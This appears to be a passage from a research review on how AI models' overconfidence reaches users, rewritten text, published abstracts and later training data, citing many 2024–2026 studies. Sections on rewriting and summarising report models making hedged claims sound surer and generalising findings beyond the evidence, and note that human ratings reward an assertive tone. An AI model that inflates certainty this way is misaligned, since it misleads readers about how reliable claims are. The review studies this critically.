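A simple version illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a person invests an amount e, earns e if her answer is right, and pays a cost of e²/2 in any case. If her answer has a probability p of being right, her expected profit is

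p × e − e²/2

which is highest when e = p. A person who believes her confidence will therefore invest an amount equal to it. With the figures for the group that saw both, expected profit rises from 0.19 before the model's help to 0.23 after it. Perfect calibration at the new accuracy would have brought 0.24. If confidence had risen by the same amount without any gain in accuracy, profit would have fallen to 0.17.

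The participants had a reason to report their real confidence. For one of their answers, the computer drew a random number between 0 and 100. If the number was below their stated confidence, they won a prize only if their answer was right. Otherwise they entered a lottery with that percentage chance of winning the prize. Participants who overstated their confidence would sometimes have to rely on their own answer when the lottery gave them a better chance. This makes it less likely that they merely copied the model's way of talking, although people do not always follow such incentives.

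The low starting level of overconfidence depends partly on which participants the researchers included. They analysed 1,161 people and left out about 200 who had often stated less than 50% confidence in the answer they had chosen, which makes little sense when there are only two options. With those people included, initial overconfidence was between 1 and 2 points.

### What the answer does and what the stated confidence adds

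Most of the rise in people's confidence occurred even when the model didn't state its own. Seeing only the model's answer raised people's confidence by 11 points, and seeing the answer with a confidence percentage raised it by 16. The percentage increased overconfidence by a statistically significant 3.4 points. It also increased accuracy by 1.5 points, but that difference could have been chance.

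People who saw only a yes or no must have guessed how reliable the model was. If they overestimated its accuracy, its agreement would have made them too confident. People and models also tended to be right on some of the same questions, with a correlation of 0.18, but people may have treated the model as a fully independent judge. Suppose a person is right 63% of the time and a model 70%. An answer they agreed on would be right about 80% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only about 76% of the time with a correlation of 0.18. A person who ignored this correlation would be overconfident by about 4 percentage points whenever they agreed with the model.

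The effects were concentrated in certain answers. Sun and colleagues split people's answers at the median of their initial confidence. Separately, they compared cases where the model stated between 80% and 90% confidence with cases where it stated more. The table shows changes relative to the group that saw nothing new.

| Answers | What people saw | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in overconfidence (points) |
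|---|---|---|---|
| Person less sure at first | Model's answer | +8.6 | +7.0 |
| Person less sure at first | Answer and confidence | +11.9 | +14.1 |
| Person surer at first | Model's answer | +2.2 | +0.7 |
| Person surer at first | Answer and confidence | +2.8 | +1.7 |
| Model at 80–90% | Model's answer | −3.3 | +13.3 |
| Model at 80–90% | Answer and confidence | −2.8 | +16.0 |
| Model above 90% | Model's answer | +10.3 | −0.5 |
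| Model above 90% | Answer and confidence | +12.5 | +4.1 |

People who were unsure of their answers, who have the most reason to consult a model, gained the most accuracy and the most overconfidence. Those who were already fairly sure hardly changed. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because someone who starts out 50% confident has more room to rise than someone who starts at 95%.

The model's own confidence mattered at least as much. When its stated confidence was 90% or lower, the model was right only about half the time. People who saw such an answer became no more accurate but much more confident. They seem to have been reassured by a stated confidence of 85%, which should have made them cautious.

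The results were worst when the person and the model were both relatively unsure, which happened in about a fifth of cases. In these cases, seeing the model's answer and confidence raised people's overconfidence by about 23 points, while their accuracy fell by 2 or 3. Such cases would have been more common if people and models had found the same questions difficult, but their confidence was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). On specialised topics that both know little about, the average effect could be closer to this worst case.

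### Estimating a score after using ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) let people hold real conversations with a model, whereas Sun and colleagues' participants saw a single word from one. In the first study, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT-4o. They had to send it at least one message per problem, with no upper limit. They rated their confidence after each answer and estimated their total score at the end.

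ChatGPT users solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5, an overestimate of almost 18 percentage points. An earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so users gained most of the accuracy it could add, but they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answers.

Participants' confidence in individual answers was a poor guide to which ones were right. On a scale from 0 ("unsure") to 100 ("certain"), it averaged 82 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.62. People with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.21).

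The participants may have overestimated their joint score mainly because they trusted ChatGPT too much. Before starting, they expected to solve 16.0 problems with its help, so most of the overestimate was there before they used it. Afterwards, they thought ChatGPT alone would have solved about 18, roughly four too many.

Using ChatGPT did not raise participants' estimates of their unaided ability. Both before and after the test, they estimated on average that they would solve 11.6 problems without AI, about two more than the earlier sample had solved.

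Working through 20 problems did not correct their high expectations, probably because nobody told them which answers were wrong. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found something similar for speed in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. People who had just used a chatbot on simple tasks overestimated the time it saved by more than people who had worked alone. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release on the ChatGPT experiments, warns that stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. A second prompt might have produced a different answer to the same problem, which would have given users a reason to doubt the first.

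The first study had no comparison group of its own that worked without AI, so it could not show how much of the overestimate came from using AI. Fernandes and colleagues added such a group in a second study of 452 people and paid participants for accurate self-assessment. Participants who used AI again performed better and overestimated how well they had done.

### Novices who were better calibrated with models

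*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers gave difficult biology questions to people with little experience of the subject. Some could use several leading language models, and others could use only the internet. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with the participants' scores.

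Both groups were badly overconfident, but model users were better calibrated. At 100% stated confidence, model users scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for people without models. Model users scored higher at every stated confidence level above 40%.

Model users were not necessarily less overconfident on average, because they gave many more ratings between 90 and 100, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was widest. In an invented example, people without models give 20 answers at 100% confidence, of which 35% are right, and 80 at 30% confidence, of which 10% are right. Their mean confidence is 44% and their accuracy is 15%, so they are overconfident by 29 points. People with models give 80 answers at 100% confidence, of which 45% are right, and 20 at 30% confidence, of which 10% are right. They are at least as accurate at each level of confidence, but their mean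 confidence is 86% and their accuracy is 38%, so they are overconfident by 48 points.

Zhang and colleagues did not report mean confidence in a way that would show whether this happened. Their comparison is still useful to a reader who sees a firm statement and wants to know how often statements that firm are right. On these questions, a novice's firm statement was more reliable if the novice had used a model. Novices who used a model also probably made many more firm statements.

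The sample was small, with ten people supplying all the written and multiple-choice answers and 47 others working on the programming tasks. Participants with models could also compare answers from several of them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they did. Someone who consults only one assistant doesn't see models disagree.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from how much accuracy people could gain. Sun and colleagues' models were right only about 7 points more often than the people who consulted them, so even a moderate rise in confidence exceeded the rise in accuracy. The biology novices knew very little at first, so they could gain much more. They were also extremely overconfident without models, which left more room for improvement. Current models are more accurate than the ones Sun and colleagues used, so the same rise in confidence would now be better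 justified on questions of ordinary difficulty.

The studies also asked people to judge different kinds of answers. Fernandes and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues asked about answers that people had reached with a model's help. Li and colleagues asked about people's own predictions, and theirs was the only study in which confidence in unaided answers seemed to follow the AI's. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, ChatGPT users' estimates of their unaided scores did not change. One possible reason is that Fernandes and colleagues explicitly asked people to imagine working without AI, which may have helped them separate their own ability from ChatGPT's. Li and colleagues' participants had just seen a series of percentages and had to give another on the same scale.

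People can also become overconfident about their unaided work if their ability falls while their confidence stays the same. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 assistant did 48% better than other students during practice but 17% worse on a later test without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students did not recognise this decline. A student who still expects 70% on a test after her true level has fallen from 70% to 60% is overconfident by 10 points.

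In an experiment with 704 people, Maier and colleagues tested a way to limit such losses. While participants practised fractions with an assistant, some saw messages about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The messages led people to request fewer complete solutions and to do better on a later test without AI.

Koch proposes that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce with AI, which improves faster than their understanding. This fits the high scores that ChatGPT users gave themselves for their joint work, but fits less well with their unchanged estimates of what they could do alone. Koch also treats the transfer of confidence from AI to people as well established, but the main evidence Koch cites, *As Confidence Aligns*, did not compare a more confident AI with a less confident one.

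The answers people reach with a model's help matter most for the text they publish, and Sun and colleagues provide the clearest estimates for those answers. Ordinary chat assistants rarely attach a percentage to an answer, so the 4.2-point rise from the answer alone is closer to everyday use than the 7.6-point rise. But assistants also give reasons in fluent prose, and readers trust longer explanations more. An experiment could give two groups the same answers from a current assistant, one in firm wording and one with suitable hedges, then measure how sure and how accurate each group became. That would show how much of users' overconfidence comes from the model's tone and how much would arise from any plausible answer.

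## How certainty changes when models write and rewrite text

A model's overconfidence can reach published text indirectly, through people who become more certain after consulting it, or directly, when the model writes or edits the text. A researcher who asks a model to tidy up an abstract may not notice that it has changed "may be" to "is".

Experiments have measured the direct route, because researchers can compare a text before and after a model rewrites it. For the route through people, Sun and colleagues recorded how sure people said they were after seeing a model's answer, but nobody seems to have studied the articles such people later wrote.

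### Measuring certainty distortion

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds after a rewrite that should have preserved its meaning. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in one text is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. It counts changes in both directions, so a rate of 60% could mean that 60% of the rewrites sound more certain, or that 30% sound more certain and 30% less certain. It also does not measure the size of each change.

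Because c can't be measured directly, the researchers used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge. It received the original and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was the original, and rated which sounded more certain on a five-label scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The researchers then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two verdicts differed only in strength, they kept the milder one. If the judge chose a different text each time, they counted a tie.

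To check the judge, 129 people compared pairs of texts in the same way, drawn from a set of 240. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The judge is therefore at least as good as one more human rater.

In a chest X-ray report, a radiologist wrote, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size." A model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size." The rewrite changes "appears" to "is" and describes the heart itself instead of its outline on the image. It also drops "top", which meant that the heart was at the upper end of the normal range. The judge gave this pair 2, the highest score for added certainty.

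Some of the judge's other scores are harder to defend. A radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite said it was difficult to determine whether there was any. Both versions leave the question open, yet the judge again gave a score of 2. Belem and colleagues printed this pair because the judge's score conflicted with an older automatic measure, so such cases may be unusual.

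### How often models make claims sound surer

The researchers took 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for containing a marker of uncertainty. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for the New York Times and the X-ray sentences for a patient without medical training. The table gives the distortion rates, followed by the ratio of rewrites that sounded more certain to rewrites that sounded less certain.

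| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
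| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, both for scientific findings and for X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often for the scientific findings, and Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

Some of the rises are unavoidable, because very tentative claims have more room to gain certainty than to lose it. The reverse is true of very confident claims, so rises and falls should roughly cancel out across a balanced set of sentences. But on the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain sentences and lowered that of only 20–50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of the findings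 that already sounded confident.

Rewriting for a newspaper caused more distortion than paraphrasing in all five models. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite adopted the wording of science journalism, such as "Researchers have" and "discovered", whereas GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original's "We find". Shorter rewrites have less room for hedges, but differences in length did not fully explain the effect.

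### Larger models and the average shift

The average change in certainty matters more to the proposed loop than the distortion rate, because rises and falls partly cancel out across many texts. Suppose every rise adds 15 percentage points to the confidence a reader infers, as when "appears" (80%) becomes "is" (95%), and every fall subtracts 15. The table applies this assumption to the news task, on which Belem and colleagues also tested larger models.

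| Model | Sounds surer | Sounds less sure | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | −2.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | +4.5 |

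A distortion rate of 75% may therefore amount to an average rise of only 3 or 4 points. The direction depends on the model. GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain, so a newspaper that used it for this task would publish slightly more cautious text. But on X-ray paraphrases, the same model raised certainty in 16.2% of cases and lowered it in 2.8%.

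Larger Claude models inflated the news findings less than smaller ones, but the larger Gemini model did not. The judge belongs to the same family as the GPT models, so it could have favoured them. An older classifier ranked the three GPT models in the same order as the judge, which makes such bias less likely.

Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, using 500 academic abstracts and 800 X-ray reports. The five original models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims in the abstracts, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, they changed only 2–5%. Abstracts are closer than single sentences to what people ask models to rewrite, so the lower rates may be more realistic. But the method for matching claims between two documents has not been checked against human judgments in the same way.

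### Rewriting the same text several times

Text on the web is often revised several times, and a model may rewrite a press release that another model drafted. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

Most of the distortion in scientific findings came from the first paraphrase, but in X-ray sentences it kept growing with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of sentences that sounded more certain grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first paraphrase and the fifth, while the share that sounded less certain hardly changed.

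If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of inflating a sentence and nothing reversed the change, 67% of sentences would be inflated after five rounds. The actual figure was 40%, probably because some sentences contain nothing for a model to strengthen. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, so models had more of them left to remove after the first round. The study did not test whether this difference was the cause.

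### Instructions and sampling

Asking a model to be careful only partly reduces distortion. The researchers added three instructions to the scientific tasks, one after another: keep the meaning, do not add unsupported content, and do not change the certainty of the original. Together, these reduced the average distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

The first two instructions reduced rises and falls in certainty by similar proportions, so most changes were still upward. The third, which was about certainty, brought rises and falls close to balance. An author who used it would still have about a 40% chance of publishing a sentence with the wrong level of certainty, but the average across many authors would barely change. That would be most of what is needed to stop the loop, although few people who ask for a quick rewrite are likely to add such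 an instruction.

Belem and colleagues also had the models always choose the most probable word instead of picking partly at random. Distortion rose by 9–20%, mostly through added certainty, so random word choice does not explain the tendency.

### How people handle the same claims

People also inflate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings were stated more strongly by the time they reached the media. In their own news task, the five models made an average of 39.7% of findings sound more certain. The 10-point gap is only a rough guide because the methods differ, but much of the inflation would also occur without AI. If a model takes over a journalist's work, it makes public text more certain only to the extent that it inflates findings more than the journalist would have.

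The models did worse in a second comparison, with the dataset's human-written news sentences about the same findings. The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human sentences and 44.3–75.3% of the models' versions. But the researchers kept only news sentences that closely matched the original finding, which may have excluded some of the worst human exaggerations. The journalists also didn't receive the same instructions as the models.

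### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can overstate a finding without removing any hedging words. "The drug reduced pain in 62% of the patients in this trial" may become "The drug reduces pain", which drops the number and turns a past result into a general claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

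Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Across the models and prompts, the same instruction roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The best models generalised much less often, and summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

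Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with those that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. Expert summaries are a stricter human baseline than ordinary news, where exaggeration is common.

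They found that the odds of a generalised conclusion fell by 76% with the least random sampling setting, which conflicts with the result of Belem and colleagues. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so neither supports a general rule about this setting, which users of a chat assistant usually cannot change.

Most models in the summary study are old, but newer systems that search for sources and write long reports have a similar fault. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that they often state oversimplified conclusions that the cited evidence does not support.

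### Revising personal prose

Models change the tone of personal writing in a consistent direction. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories from online forums and spoken interviews. He measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the frequency of contractions. When he asked the models to improve the stories, all three shifted each feature in the same direction. They used longer words and fewer first-person pronouns, and they cut connectives that gave reasons, so the narrator's explanations became more abstract. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% but did not reverse them.

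None of the 13 features measures certainty, but the loss of first-person pronouns is relevant because a writer who doesn't use "I" cannot say "I think" or "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues found that hedges of this kind made readers more cautious than impersonal ones did. A revised story could therefore sound more certain to readers even if the model kept every "may" and "perhaps".

### Hedging in published research since 2022

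If many authors use models this way, hedges should become rarer in published text. Researchers have looked for this trend mainly in science, where large collections of dated abstracts are available.

The largest reported fall in hedging is in machine learning papers. *SciZoom* (2026) compared papers from four leading conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedges in their abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words (22.8%), while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed as common as before.

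Comparing two periods cannot show whether a change is new or continues an older trend. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, cites a study of 2,652 articles in the journal Science, which found that hedges became rarer between 1997 and 2021, before chat assistants existed. Two larger studies therefore estimated the earlier trend and checked for departures from it.

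*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) covers 1.8 million articles from 256 engineering journals. From March 2023 to the end of 2025, hedges in abstracts were 13% less frequent than the trend up to 2022 predicted, and emphatic words such as "clearly" were 20% more frequent. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) examines about 639,000 preprints, papers that authors post before peer review. After November 2022, the trend in hedging turned downward in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, but upward in medicine.

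| Text | Comparison | Hedges | Assertive or emphatic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning abstracts | Before and after ChatGPT | −22.8% | No change |
| Engineering abstracts | With the earlier trend | −13.0% | +20.1% |
| Engineering articles, main text | Before and after ChatGPT | +2.1% (not significant) | +16.5% |
| AI preprint abstracts | Change in trend | Downward | No significant change |
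| Quantitative biology preprint abstracts | Change in trend | Downward | No significant change |
| Statistics preprint abstracts | Change in trend | Downward | Upward |
| Medical preprint abstracts | Change in trend | Upward | Upward |

These percentages amount to few words. Engineering abstracts averaged 176 words and 23 hedges per 10,000 words before 2023, or about 0.4 hedges each. A 13% fall means roughly one fewer hedge in every 19 abstracts. The counts rely on fixed lists of words, so they miss uncertainty expressed in other ways, and they don't show whether leaving out a hedge was justified.

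The fall in hedging also seems limited to abstracts. Cokyasar found no significant change in hedging in the main text of 12,866 engineering articles. Abstracts may already have been the less cautious part of a paper. Thelwall had a language model rate how strongly authors in eight journals stated their main result. Outside the humanities and social sciences, claims were stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. Someone who reads only the abstract, or a later model that trains on it, may therefore get a more confident version of the finding than the full paper gives.

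### Whether models caused the change

None of these trends can be confidently attributed to language models. The studies have no control group, because no comparable body of writing was unaffected by the new tools. Machine translation, editorial policies and fashions in scientific writing could also have changed over the same years. Hubarava and Ineichen and Cokyasar both say that their designs cannot identify a cause.

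Some evidence does point to models as a cause. In engineering abstracts, 31 words typical of model output, such as "underscore" and "intricate", became 82% more frequent than the earlier trend predicted, while four equally formal words that models do not favour became less frequent. Models therefore probably wrote or edited many abstracts, and the rewriting experiments show that many models remove uncertainty when they rewrite text.

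But hedges did not decline in the main text of the engineering articles, although typical model words increased there by 99%, even more than in abstracts. Authors may ask models to condense a paper into an abstract but only to correct the language of the rest, and condensing may remove more hedges. The engineering result and the opposite trend in medical preprints are both hard to explain if all models simply strip hedges from whatever they edit.

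Models could plausibly have been used widely enough to explain the trend. If they revised a third of engineering abstracts and removed 40% of the hedges in each, hedges would fall by 13% overall. Authors disclosed AI help with writing in only 3.7% of the 2025 articles Cokyasar sampled. Even if models had removed every hedge from those papers, the total would have fallen by less than 4%, so if models caused the decline, most of it would have to come from undisclosed use. A better test would compare authors' own drafts with the versions they published after using a model.

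### How much public text models write

The certainty of public text also depends on how much of it comes from models. Recent estimates range from 10% to 50%, largely because they count different things.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough estimate of how much of the web contains AI text in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. They then corrected for human pages that the detectors wrongly flagged and AI pages that the detectors missed. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

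In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI in only 10% of English-language pages from the same archive in July 2026. They counted the pages that a single detector flagged and did not correct for its errors, which may explain part of the gap. The restriction to English does not explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

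Both figures include many old pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found a similar share for new websites in mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found that about half of new English-language articles were written mainly by models.

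| Estimate | What it counts | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

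Graphite also found that the share of new articles written by models had stayed near 50% since early 2025. The share among all pages can still rise, because new pages are being added to older ones that people wrote. That does not explain why the rise has sped up, but Graphite counted only articles and lists, and the use of models may be growing faster on other kinds of page.

AI text is less common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues estimated its share at 11.6% for the most central group, which includes large platforms and institutions, and 27.5% for the least central, which consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. They also cite a survey of 1,500 American newspapers that found AI use in about 9% of articles in summer 2025. For a reader who keeps to well-known sources, the share of AI text will therefore be lower than the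 overall figures.

None of these studies measured how certain the text sounds. Dolezal and colleagues came closest when they tested six common beliefs about AI text online. They found more positive language as AI text spread, but no significant fall in factual accuracy.

The rewriting experiments may also describe only a small part of this material. In Graphite's sample, one detector labelled 1.9% of articles as containing AI-assisted text and another labelled 6.4% as a mixture of human and AI writing, though both may miss light editing. When a model writes an article from a short request, it has no original text whose hedges it could drop. How certain the article sounds then depends on how confidently the model writes by default and on whether the person who publishes it checks the claims.

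## How the next model learns confidence from text and from ratings

A model can pick up a confident manner in pretraining, from text published by people and earlier models, and in post-training, where it learns partly from ratings of its own answers. Those ratings can reward a sure tone even if nobody publishes the answers.

### What confident text can teach a model

A model that trains on many confident sentences can learn three separate things:

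- the facts they assert, such as the year in which a bridge opened;
- the wording of certainty, such as writing "the bridge opened in 1932" without "probably";
- the link between wording and truth, meaning how much more often firm claims are right than hedged ones.

Training text does not label claims as true or false, so a model can learn the link between firm wording and truth only indirectly, for instance because firm claims agree with the rest of the text more often than hedged ones do. The model's confidence becomes less informative only if this link weakens.

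An invented example shows why. A body of text contains 1,000 claims, 700 firm and 300 hedged. The firm claims are right 90% of the time and the hedged ones 60%. The table shows how four changes affect the link between firmness and accuracy.

| Text | Firm claims | Hedged claims | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700, 90% right | 300, 60% right | 30 points |
| 100 true claims become false | 700, 80% right | 300, 50% right | 30 points |
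| Every claim sounds one step surer | 700, 90% right | 300, 60% right | 30 points |
| Half the hedges removed | 850, 85% right | 150, 60% right | 25 points |
| All the hedges removed | 1,000, 81% right | None | None |

In the second row, the model learns more false facts, but a firm claim is still much more likely to be true than a hedged one. In the third, "may be" becomes "probably is" and "is" becomes "is certainly". A model that copies this wording will sound too sure, but its readers can still tell its stronger claims from its weaker ones. Removing all the hedges changes no facts, so 81% of the claims are still right, but 120 of the 190 false claims lose the hedges that marked them.

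In text that models write by default, the link between hedging and error is already weak. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions, some with missing context. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but the models hedged so rarely that only about a quarter of their wrong answers contained a hedge. If a later model trained on such answers, its training data would contain some connection between hedging and error, but most of the errors would be stated without a hedge.

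### Copying confidence from another model's answers

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the confidence in a model's training text but not the answers. They had a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, answer trivia questions and state its confidence from 1 to 100. They then trained its base version, which had no post-training, on 10,000 of these answers.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on the original confidence numbers. For another copy, they replaced each number with an estimate from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. They left the reasoning and final answers unchanged, and kept only examples whose wording fit the new number.

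| Model | Accuracy on new question sets | ECE on new question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 25.8% | 0.54 |
| Trained on its original confidence | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| Trained on the probe's confidence | 28.0% | 0.13 |

The two trained models were equally accurate, so the large difference in calibration came from the confidence in their training examples. The first model reproduced nearly all of the original model's calibration error. This is strong evidence that a model can learn another model's overconfidence from text, but the conditions were ideal for copying. Every example stated confidence as a number, which web text rarely does, the two models were closely related, and no human writing was mixed into the training data.

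### Tracing stated confidence to training data

Another approach starts from a finished model and looks for the training text behind its confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, did this with OLMo models, whose training data is public. They asked whether a model's confidence depends more on text about the question or on text that is only about confidence.

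For each of 4,817 questions, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and then states the probability that its answer is correct.
2. A search engine retrieves the ten training examples whose words best match the question and answer. These are the content examples.
3. It also retrieves the ten that best match the request for a probability and the number the model gave. These are the confidence examples.
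4. The researchers estimate how much each example influenced the model's response.
5. They compare every content example with every confidence example and count which has more influence.

The fourth step uses gradients. A gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make a piece of text more likely. If a training example and the model's response call for similar changes, the example probably helped to produce the response. The influence score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients,

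influence = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

where g₁ is the gradient for the training example and g₂ is the gradient for the question, answer and stated confidence together. A score of 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The final measure is the ratio of comparisons won by content examples to those won by confidence examples. A value below 1 means that generic talk about confidence had more influence.

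| Model | Ratio of wins | Comparisons won by content examples |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |

OLMo2-13B, the largest of the three, was the only one below 1. Xia and colleagues suggest that it may have learned how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. If so, adding confident text on any one subject to the training data could make such a model more confident on every subject.

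The evidence for this is thin. A ratio of 0.78 means confidence examples won only 56% of comparisons. Averaging the scores instead of counting wins reversed the result for OLMo2-13B, giving the content examples the higher mean influence. The ratio barely changed when the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation (0.75 for OLMo2-13B and 1.41 for OLMo2-7B). They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the score mostly reflects the question, answer and request, and does little to explain why the model chose a particular number.

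Influence estimates also have more general limits. The search matched words, so it could miss relevant text with different wording, and it covered only a tiny part of the training data. Gradient scores for single examples are noisy and sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining the model without those examples. A high score also does not show whether an example made the model more or less confident. Retraining would settle these questions, but repeating it for thousands of examples would take far too much computation.

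### How ratings reward a sure tone

A model can learn to sound confident from human ratings, not just from published text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, the language model can learn to sound sure even if its original training text was hedged appropriately. Grading answers only as right or wrong gives a model no reason to remove words like "possibly".

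*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared answers written with different degrees of assertiveness and found that raters preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also affected how they marked errors, so a confident tone may have led them to miss some mistakes.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same preference in four collections of ratings that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly rarer in the chosen answers (2.72%, compared with 2.95%). The raters therefore disliked hedges but did not prefer explicit certainty. Removing hedges may still affect readers in much the same way as adding expressions of certainty. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain statements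 nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that opened with an expression of certainty.

If hedged answers are wrong more often, a rater who carefully checks the facts will rightly reject more of them. To isolate the effect of tone, a researcher has to vary the hedging while keeping the answer the same.

### Reward models and hedged answers

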